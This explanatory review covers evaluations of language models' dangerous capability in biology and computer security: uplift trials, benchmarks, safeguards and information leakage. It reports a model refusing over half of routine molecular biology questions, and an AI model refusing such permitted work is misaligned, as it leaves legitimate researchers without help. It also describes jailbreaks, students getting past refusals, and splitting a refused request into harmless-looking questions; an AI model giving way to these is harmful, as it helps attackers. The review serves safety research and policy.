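# Dangerous capability of language models in biology and computer security, and the leakage of hazardous information

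## Basic concepts of uplift, safeguards and leakage

Large language models write text and computer code, and a model that can help an immunology student or a company's network engineer can in principle help someone who wants to start an outbreak or break into the company's network. Since 2023, the firms that build these models, academic researchers and government institutes have tried to find out how much the models would help such people. They have concentrated on biology, where the possible harm is large because an infectious agent can spread far beyond its first victims, and on computer security, where much of an attacker's work consists of reading and writing code, which models do well. Models have carried out whole attacks on simulated computer networks. In biology, they do very well on written tests, but the results from the laboratory are much weaker.

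### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the resources they already have, usually the internet. A model that prints an alarming paragraph provides no uplift if a search engine would have turned up the same paragraph. When the research institute RAND (2024) studied the planning of biological attacks, its researchers collected what they called "unfortunate outputs" from language models and concluded that these mostly mirrored what was already on the internet.

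To measure uplift, a tester needs a comparison group that works without the model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the usual design. Testers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the model. Both groups do the same tasks, and graders score the answers without knowing which group wrote them. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores.

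In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, and it saw no uplift from the model (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). The participants with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help. Anthropic takes this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many suppose, though a trial this small, with such easy procedures, is weak evidence.

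An uplift measurement depends on the baseline as much as on the model. OpenAI's safety framework compares a model with the tools that people had in 2021. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a much later baseline. Its trial compared novices who planned with a new model, Beam, against novices who planned with Kimi K3, which had already been released. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 on the task and the Beam group 0.4. The trial was small, covered a single pathogen and did not reach statistical significance. Even taken at face value, the result only shows whether Beam would add to what people can already get, not whether novices do better with Kimi K3 than with the internet. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, a series of small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

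### The stages between intent and harm

A person who wants to cause harm with a biological agent has to plan, obtain materials, make the agent, test it and release it. Studies divide this sequence differently (OpenAI's 2024 study has five stages, from "ideation" to release), but in all of them the kind of obstacle changes along the way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sorts the stages by obstacle. Planning mainly requires information. Obtaining materials is constrained by physical limits and by the checks that suppliers of synthetic DNA make on their orders. Making the agent requires tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a reaction has reached the right point. Release is again a physical and practical problem. Text from a model can help directly with the need for information, and much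 less directly with the other obstacles.

Researchers disagree about how much the need for practical skill limits the uplift that models can provide. The Los Alamos pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) starts from the view that untrained people are more often stopped by a lack of skill than by a lack of knowledge. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide a motivated user towards a weapon, and that others overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Anterola and colleagues take this challenge seriously, but they point out that neither this work nor recent demonstrations of laboratory automation show anyone completing the whole chain of steps.

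For computer attacks, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage chain drawn up by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares a tool that exploits a weakness in it, delivers the tool, triggers it, installs something lasting, controls that remotely, and finally carries out the aim of the attack, such as theft, sabotage or extortion. In a company's network, the first machine the attacker breaks into is often unimportant, so the attacker also has to move to others, a step called lateral movement.

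Every stage of a cyberattack happens on computers, so a model with the right software can attempt all of them itself, and testers can watch it do so on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. Nobody can responsibly test a whole biological attack this way, and Anterola and colleagues note that sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that there is no record to check estimates against. Data will eventually expose a wrong estimate about cybercrime but may never expose one about bioterrorism.

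### Why novices and experts gain differently

Here, a novice is a person without training in the field, and an expert is one with advanced training or professional practice in it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, think that people with some university biology may gain more than novices do, because they can ask a precise question and notice a bad answer. Someone from a neighbouring discipline can use a model to work in an unfamiliar field. A specialist mostly gains speed, breadth and help when an experiment fails. States gain least in proportion because they start from a high level, although Chan and colleagues add that a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms when an actor already has the staff and laboratories to use it.

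An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, goes further and treats novice uplift as a late signal, arguing that experts will benefit from a model first. It notes that neither the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo nor whoever was behind the 2001 anthrax letters fits the description of a novice. Expert uplift is hard to measure, however, because experts differ so much in what they already know that two small groups of them are barely comparable. The essay suggests having each expert do matched tasks with and without a model, so that each is their own control.

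In computer security, Rodriguez and colleagues make a related distinction between capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. With throughput uplift, a skilled intruder may learn nothing new from a model but still do ten times as much work.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance in a developer's rules, at which the developer requires stronger protection. Anterola and colleagues show that the lower biological thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with little or basic training who want to make known biological agents, while the upper ones concern expert teams, novel agents or work that a model could complete alone.

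### How hazardous knowledge enters a model, and how developers withhold it

During training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. That text includes scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions, so the model learns virology along with other subjects. This knowledge is spread across the parameters, so an engineer cannot delete it from one place. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, but this also has limits. Chan and colleagues describe Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further.

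Most developers rely instead on safeguards, which are any measures a developer takes to keep a model from giving harmful help. There are four main ones, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the company using or preparing all of them.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further on examples of refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it turns down dangerous requests. This changes the model's responses but leaves the knowledge in its parameters. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls it an open question whether such methods hold up reliably. For requests with both good and bad uses, OpenAI trains its models to give the general idea but withhold the detail a novice would need. This presumably restrains experts less, since they can fill in more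 of that detail themselves.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It serves as a backup when the main model fails to refuse. In monitoring, automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse over time, and the company can suspend an account or, in egregious cases, inform the police. A developer can also restrict access so that only vetted users get the most capable version. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes one such programme, which offers a life-sciences model to trusted developers working on defence against disease.

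### Jailbreaks and the routes of leakage

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most are narrow and yield only an answer or two. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, which makes it far more useful for a long project that involves many questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would need only about a 7% chance of success to produce that result, so a safeguard that blocks most single attempts may still fail against a persistent attacker.

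Information leakage is hazardous knowledge or work that reaches a user despite the safeguards. A jailbreak is the most obvious route, but leakage can also happen when every safeguard works as designed. For example, a user might ask what services an office network normally runs, then why a short program fails, then how administrators usually organise their accounts. Students and engineers ask such questions every day, and each answer is harmless on its own, but together the answers may amount to help that the model would have refused to give all at once. Checking each answer separately will miss this, so any measure of leakage has to cover the whole series. Monitoring has the best chance of catching it, though a company sees only the traffic on its own service. This route favours people with some training, because the user must know which questions to ask.

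An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download, run and alter. Classifiers, monitoring and limits on access run on the developer's systems, so they don't protect copies that other people run. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train it away. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) therefore considers even well-hardened guardrails on commercial models insufficient. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the best safeguards on closed models give little practical security if highly capable and permissive open-weight models are free to download. Open models that are much less capable than closed ones undermine those safeguards less. Because safeguards on models are limited in this way, policy proposals also include other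 measures. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises nine measures from RAND, which include disrupting access to materials as well as managing access to information.

Leakage and uplift can come apart. RAND's "unfortunate outputs" were hazardous information that reached a user, and they gave that user nothing new.

### A worked example with five steps

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real attack. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, all of which must succeed, and an unaided person has a 50% chance at each. Their chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. If a model raises the chance of success at two of the steps to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 10.1%.

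| Case | Chance at each step | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 3.1% |
| Good help with two steps | 90%, 90%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 10.1% |
| Perfect help with the same two | 100%, 100%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 12.5% |
| One very hard step, no help | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 1% | 0.06% |
| One very hard step, good help with two others | 90%, 90%, 50%, 50%, 1% | 0.2% |

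Good help with two steps roughly triples the overall chance of success, from 3.1% to 10.1%. Perfect help adds little more, because the other three steps cap the result at 12.5%. If one step is a bottleneck, meaning it is very hard, the same help still triples the overall chance, but only to 0.2%. A trial limited to the easier steps could therefore accurately measure a large uplift while the danger remained small. A model that raised the chance of success at only the hard step, from 1% to 50%, would multiply the overall chance by fifty. Defenders can halve the overall chance by halving the chance of success at any one step.

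The weak point of the example is its assumption that the steps are independent, because skill carries over from step to step. Suppose half of all attackers are competent and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average at every step is still 50%, but about 30% of attackers complete all five steps, nearly ten times the original figure, and almost all of them come from the competent half. In their biological model, Anterola and colleagues address this by defining each probability as the chance of success for a given type of actor who has already completed the earlier steps. Multiplying is then exact, but it requires probabilities that nobody has measured for biology.

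The example also allows the attacker only one route and one try at each step. Anterola and colleagues observe that some stages, such as obtaining materials, offer several routes, so a person who fails by one may succeed by another. Retries matter even more. Three independent tries at each 50% step would raise the overall chance from 3.1% to 51%. A failed attempt on a computer network may take only minutes, while a failed laboratory procedure may take weeks and require fresh materials, so accounting for retries usually changes the estimate much more in computer security.

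A step also doesn't always simply succeed or fail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of reconnaissance, the early study of a target, which in some attacks can hardly fail but can be done well or badly. If a model improves reconnaissance, later steps become more likely to succeed, but a tester who scored reconnaissance alone as a success or failure would record no uplift.

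Bottlenecks can also change over time. Anterola and colleagues expect automated laboratories and design software to turn some of biology's physical and tacit-knowledge obstacles into informational ones, and they treat the protection those obstacles now give as temporary.

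## The first biology tests, 2023 to 2024

An early test of whether chatbots could help untrained people start a pandemic took place in a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how students without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four and spent one hour asking chatbots for this help. They could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, up to 25 questions, and could also use several weaker chatbots.

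By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses with pandemic potential, pointed the students to published laboratory methods and suggested paying others to do work the students could not do. Two groups met occasional refusals, which they got past with existing jailbreaks, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-capable agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified", even to people with almost no laboratory training.

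The condition in that sentence matters because Soice and colleagues did not think any of the four viruses especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. They attributed this more to gaps in public knowledge about suitable agents than to weaknesses in the chatbots. The chatbots did overlook a requirement that makes one of the viruses much harder to obtain. The students also ran out of time before they could ask for guidance through a laboratory procedure.

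The exercise is weak evidence, as its organisers acknowledged. They call it a "qualitative classroom exercise", without detailed records of the prompts, and they based their paper on what each group reported at the end. The students had already heard experts talk about biological risk, so they knew more than a random member of the public. The most important limitation is that there was no control group using only a search engine for the hour. Calling the agents "widely accessible" implies a comparison with how accessible they were before, which the exercise did not test. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to say how much of what they found came from the chatbots.

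Developers were worried as well. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, also from 2023, treated that year's models as a warning of near-term risks and called for much more analysis. The obvious next step was to add the missing group.

### Two controlled studies in January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a red-team exercise at RAND, in which researchers played the attackers. Twelve teams of three each planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a language model, LLM A for one and LLM B for the other. RAND does not name the models, which date from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. RAND suggested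 that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models.

Eight judges, four from biology and four from security, scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave separate scores for the biology and for the operation, and RAND combined the two by taking the square root of their product. This gives uneven plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. One team scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, so its combined score was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

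| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans came close to the satisfactory range on the judges' scale.

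Scores among the internet-only teams differed by up to 1.33 points, six times the gap between teams with and without a model, partly because some scenarios were harder than others and partly because the teams had different people. RAND also ran three extra teams. One of them, whose members knew language models well but had no background in biology or operations, got the best score of all fifteen teams, 5.24. Chat logs and RAND's conversations with the team attribute the score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. However, the judges did not discuss this team's plan jointly, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With the same deduction, it would not have ranked first. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) concluded that who is on a team probably matters more than whether the team has a chatbot.

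OpenAI published its own study in the same month, with more people and much shorter tasks. It recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each participant worked alone on five tasks written by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon.

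On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and of the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI is wary of the completeness figures because models produce long answers, while people who search the web don't write down everything they find. Participants with the model did not finish faster or find the tasks easier. None of the differences was statistically significant.

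### Refusals and other obstacles to comparison

RAND's teams used models with their safeguards in place. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users mostly went back to searching the web. One team said that the model "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the literature. Model B answered more readily, but its answers came in small pieces and needed checking, and some users doubted that they gained anything after that work. Users were also poor judges of the help they got. One team reported that it had got the information it needed from model B, but its plan received the lowest score of the twelve.

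A model can fail to help because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to refuse. RAND's result does not distinguish between these. The distinction matters because a better jailbreak would overcome only the refusals. Mouton and colleagues note that they did not test models without guardrails.

OpenAI removed this obstacle only for the experts, who used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Because the two groups used different models, the experts' larger gain (0.88 against 0.25) is not evidence that experts benefit more from a model than beginners do. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median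 age of 25.

The studies also differ in most other ways. RAND had teams work for weeks on an open-ended plan, while OpenAI had individuals spend 20 to 30 minutes on each question and scored their answers with a fixed marking scheme. Under that scheme, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps in that part of the answer. Walsh objects that someone who slipped once at the start could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule makes some sense because a real project would also fail at the missed step, but it hides partial knowledge that a second attempt or a colleague could complete. OpenAI lists the lack of refusals, the larger sample, the scoring and the task design as possible reasons why it found a mild uplift and RAND found none.

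### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Both studies were too small to detect a modest effect. RAND estimated that its exercise could detect a change of about one point on the nine-point scale, so it would probably have missed a half-point improvement in plans made with a model's help. Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh quotes a stronger headline conclusion, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group, and considers it a possible overstatement because the exercise tested only planning.

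OpenAI's result led to a more technical dispute about how to correct for multiple comparisons. A researcher who makes many comparisons will find some apparent effects by chance. With ten independent comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which would lower it to 0.005 for each of the ten. OpenAI applied this correction and found nothing significant, but noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and so needed no correction.

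Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was among the critics. He did not find the result reassuring, since a real group could take more time, work together and learn from its mistakes. He argued that even a tiny effect could change the world when biological weapons are involved, and that GPT-4's limits cannot be used to predict those of its successor.

The disagreement is about which mistake to guard against. The correction protects against false alarms, which is usually what a scientist announcing a discovery wants. But OpenAI designed its study as a tripwire, and it concedes that missing a danger may then be far worse than raising a false alarm. However, dropping the correction after seeing the data, and keeping only the measure that then becomes statistically significant, can make weak results look strong. On almost every task, more participants also scored at least 8 out of 10 with the model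 than without it, but these differences were not significant either. Together, the results suggest that GPT-4 without refusals probably helped experts write somewhat better answers. OpenAI said it did not know whether an improvement of that size mattered.

### Is public information harmless?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published studies in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and judged that popular fears went beyond the evidence. Several of them work for the language model developers Cohere and Mistral, and others work at universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute. They criticise the MIT exercise for having no baseline. Of the studies that did have one, RAND's and OpenAI's found no significant uplift, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without publishing enough detail for anyone to check. They also observe that Gryphon Scientific was involved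 in all three of these studies, so the evidence was less independent than it looked.

More fundamentally, Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected better information from a model to success at any stage after planning. OpenAI's study gives them some support. Its staff were surprised that a quick search turned up step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting advice, and reasoned that if bioterrorism is still rare, something other than information is probably holding people back. In the database that Mouton and colleagues consulted, 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years involved a biological weapon, about one in 5,800, and the median number of deaths was zero. But OpenAI's inference has a gap, because the record would look much the same if hardly anyone had wanted to try.

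Peppin and colleagues also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials, though that is still a very large number of people to have to trust. One of their two sources is testimony to the US Senate by Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the MIT exercise. He warns in its title of the proliferation of agents "as lethal as nuclear devices".

The usual reply to the sceptics is that public information can still be hard to use, because it is scattered across many specialist papers that a person has to find, understand and put in order. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the help models give as "democratizing" competence. Its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a familiar protein in a public database and got lost in the results, but a chatbot could have explained the terms. OpenAI similarly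 describes synthesizing existing text as the core strength of the models of the time. If this is right, RAND's finding that the models' worst outputs mostly mirrored the internet is less reassuring than it first appears, because the models would help by gathering and explaining that information.

This kind of help should still show up in a controlled study, because a team that finishes its reading sooner should write a better plan in the same seven weeks. RAND's teams didn't, and OpenAI's participants saved no time. Both results count against the reply, at least for the models of 2023. But people who don't know a field would benefit most from having it explained, and neither study tested them properly. RAND included two extra teams with little experience of either biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the fifteen. Both teams had a model, but no comparable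 team worked without one, so nobody can tell whether the models helped them a little or not at all. The MIT students were the right people to test, but they had no control group.

Peppin and colleagues describe biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and say that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Much of their case rests on RAND's and OpenAI's results, which came from 2023 models. Newer models had appeared by the time their review came out in December 2024. They mention OpenAI's report that one of these, o1, could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, though OpenAI still rated the risk as limited. Brent and McKelvey, who reached the opposite conclusion a year later, were writing about even newer models.

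## Expert scores in biology and stronger protection, 2024 to 2025

A trial like RAND's takes months, and by 2024 developers were releasing models faster than anyone could repeat one, so they turned to benchmarks as a quicker check. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so a tester can run it on any number of models and compare the scores. Benchmarks cannot measure uplift, because nobody uses the model to do anything during the test. Still, rising scores were a major reason developers decided they could no longer dismiss the biological danger.

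*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, examined what eight developers had published about their biology tests. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common benchmarks were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test.

### What the benchmarks measure

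Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*, at a cost of more than $200,000. Specialists worked out how a model might help an attacker and wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The benchmark is only a proxy (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) because publishing truly hazardous questions would have leaked hazardous information. The writers instead asked about knowledge that leads up to such information, is close to it or is one component of it. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes a smaller version with 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology.

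The benchmark was also meant to test unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove knowledge from a model. For this purpose a low score matters most, because a model that lacks the neighbouring facts probably lacks the hazardous ones too. Li and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove that a model is unsafe, since the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

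LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers ordinary biological research. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 original as a set of multiple-choice tasks in which a model finds facts in papers, reads figures, consults databases, works with DNA sequences and corrects laboratory procedures. For the procedure tasks, the question writers put a mistake into a published procedure and asked what had gone wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that invented mistakes resemble real ones. They add that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

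The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures skills closer to those that worry biosecurity specialists. According to SecureBio, it has 322 questions on practical virology. Many are about why an experiment failed, and some include images to interpret. The test focuses on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and leaves out openly hazardous material. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer with a web search. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about danger than the other two tests, and compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz.

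The scoring is also stricter. A VCT question usually presents between four and ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no others. A blind guess succeeds 25% of the time on WMDP, but only about 3% of the time on a VCT question with five statements, which has 31 possible selections.

### Models overtake the experts

Virologists took the test with questions from their own specialities and access to the internet, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists, even within their specialities.

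This weakened one of the sceptics' better arguments, that models add little to what people can already find online. RAND had found that the worst outputs of earlier models mostly matched information on the internet, but these virologists could use the internet and still got most of the questions wrong. So for problems of this kind, o3 offered something that an expert could not quickly find by searching.

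However, the strict scoring may exaggerate the gap. A virologist who misjudges one statement gets nothing for the question but might still be able to do the experiment. If every question had five statements and a test-taker judged each one independently, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵), and someone who judged 85% correctly would get about 44%. On these assumptions, o3 doubled the experts' score by judging about one more statement in nine correctly.

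Other benchmarks gave similar results. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models, dating from November 2022 to April 2025, on eight benchmarks, ten times each. On the VCT questions without images, o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists. Ho and Berg combined Justen's figures with a 2025 RAND comparison by Dev and colleagues and the developers' own reports. Most models scored below human experts in early 2023, but two years later the best models scored clearly above them on most of the benchmarks, and several benchmarks had little room left for higher scores.

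By 2026, SecureBio had added tests of routine molecular biology, laboratory work with especially worrying human pathogens, and research problems that require very rare knowledge. The table compares a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, with the best of the thirteen open-weight models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026.

| Test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
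|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, full test with images | 22.1% | 52.0% | not tested |
| VCT, 2026 revision, text only | 21.1% | not tested | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
| Rare expert knowledge | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The two model columns are only roughly comparable, because SecureBio revised some tests between April and November and the testers used different settings. The expert figures are also rough, because many experts answered only some of the questions. Still, the margins between models and experts are large. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who took the full VCT. On the pathogen test, even the weakest open-weight model scored 48.3%, well above the expert reference.

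Testers have also begun to measure what models can do with software. In another SecureBio benchmark, models design DNA sequences and write instructions for a laboratory robot, and GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on those tasks too. But computers check most of this work, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that a DNA design can pass the automatic checks and still fail in a laboratory.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

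In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the protections of its AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which it had never used for a model before. The company had reserved this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections include tighter security against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers that look for requests about such weapons. (By 2026 Anthropic was using different thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.)

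Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as calling the step "precautionary and provisional" and saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4. The company had been able to rule them out for every earlier model, but it did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

Ten biology evaluations informed this judgement, including LAB-Bench, the VCT and sessions in which experts probed the model for dangerous help. Anthropic also ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and Anthropic reported that those who also had Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high. This gain was far larger than the one OpenAI found with GPT-4 a year earlier, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. It was half the fivefold gain that Anthropic had set as its threshold for significant additional risk.

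Ho and Berg could not work out where the fivefold threshold came from. Five times 25% is 125%, so if the scale stopped at 100%, no group could have reached it, however good the model was. Anthropic did not publish the scoring range or the marking scheme, so outsiders cannot tell whether two and a half times was a near miss or a modest result. The company's decision didn't depend on the answer, because it only had to decide whether it could still rule out the danger.

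In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models might carry a higher risk of helping people create biological weapons (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*). In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

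OpenAI had not given o3 the same label in April, although o3 had already outscored most of the virologists. A high benchmark score alone was therefore not enough to trigger the stronger protections. The company gave at least as much weight to the trend in its models' capabilities and the consequences of acting too late.

A precaution of this kind also hinders legitimate users. When SecureBio ran its test of routine molecular biology on Opus 4, the model refused more than half of the questions, though they covered methods that almost any molecular biology laboratory uses. It refused over 90% of the questions on human pathogens.

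### What a high score can establish

Poor results on these benchmarks are more informative than good ones. If a model can't answer questions about virology, it is unlikely to guide anyone through a virology project. Ho and Berg consider a good score highly ambiguous, because benchmarks nearly always leave out complications of real work. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes how people disagree when a model scores among the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants. Some infer that it could soon teach a terrorist, and others reply that it is only repeating what anyone could have looked up.

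A saturated test, one on which most models score near the top, provides little evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a model that could help a novice make a weapon would pass a test 95% of the time, while a model that couldn't would pass 10% of the time. A pass would then multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by 9.5. If 90% of the harmless models also pass a few years later, a pass multiplies those odds by less than 1.1. Hardly any model fails by then, so the developer can no longer use the test to rule out the danger.

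Anthropic took a similar position in May 2025, though not on every test. It described the VCT as saturated because Opus 4 had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time, though above that baseline, was still below 44%, and faulty questions could hardly explain all the missing points.

One remedy is to write harder tests. Laurent and colleagues replaced LAB-Bench with more than 1,900 new tasks, most of which require a written answer and many of which require the model to find the right paper or file itself. The same models scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower than on the original, and did especially badly when they had to retrieve an exact record from a specialised database. Evidently, they had done well on the original partly because it gave them the material and a short list of answers to choose from.

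Written answers take longer to mark, so testers increasingly use another model to mark them. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at RAND tried this with instructions for common laboratory procedures in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They found that a model could supply relevant steps, but they wanted the automatic grader checked more rigorously before anyone relied on it.

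RAND returned to the problem of benchmark saturation in August 2026 with *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. Many questions no longer separated one model from another. Among those that still did, recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that specialists think are relevant to real risks. An average over a whole benchmark can hide these gains because it includes easy questions on which scores are already at the maximum.

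Refusals also make scores hard to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts a refusal on the VCT as a wrong answer, so a model that could answer correctly can get a low score by refusing. SecureBio also reports scores that exclude refused questions, but two models may refuse different questions, so their scores may not be comparable. A low score is evidence of limited knowledge only if the tester knows that the model was trying to answer.

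Ho and Berg object even more strongly to how little developers disclose about their other evaluations. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan could help someone write one. But developers also left out details with no obvious hazard, such as the range of possible scores or how hard testers had tried to draw out a model's full ability. Companies have a reason to test lightly, because a worrying result can delay a product. Outside testers have less reason to do so, but they often get no access before release. Ho and Berg found no published biology evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

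They conclude that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they still think Anthropic was largely justified. Both judgements can hold if missing a danger would be worse than raising a false alarm, as OpenAI had conceded it might be in its 2024 study. This reasoning is easier to accept while the restrictions are provisional and someone is working on better evidence.

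SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks on similar grounds. It accepts that uplift studies, in which people do biological tasks, would be the strongest evidence, but it ranks benchmarks above purely theoretical argument. Benchmarks are also the only kind of evidence that anyone can gather again for every model.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Answering a benchmark question requires no laboratory work. If the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is tacit knowledge, a model could answer every question correctly and still be of little use to a beginner.

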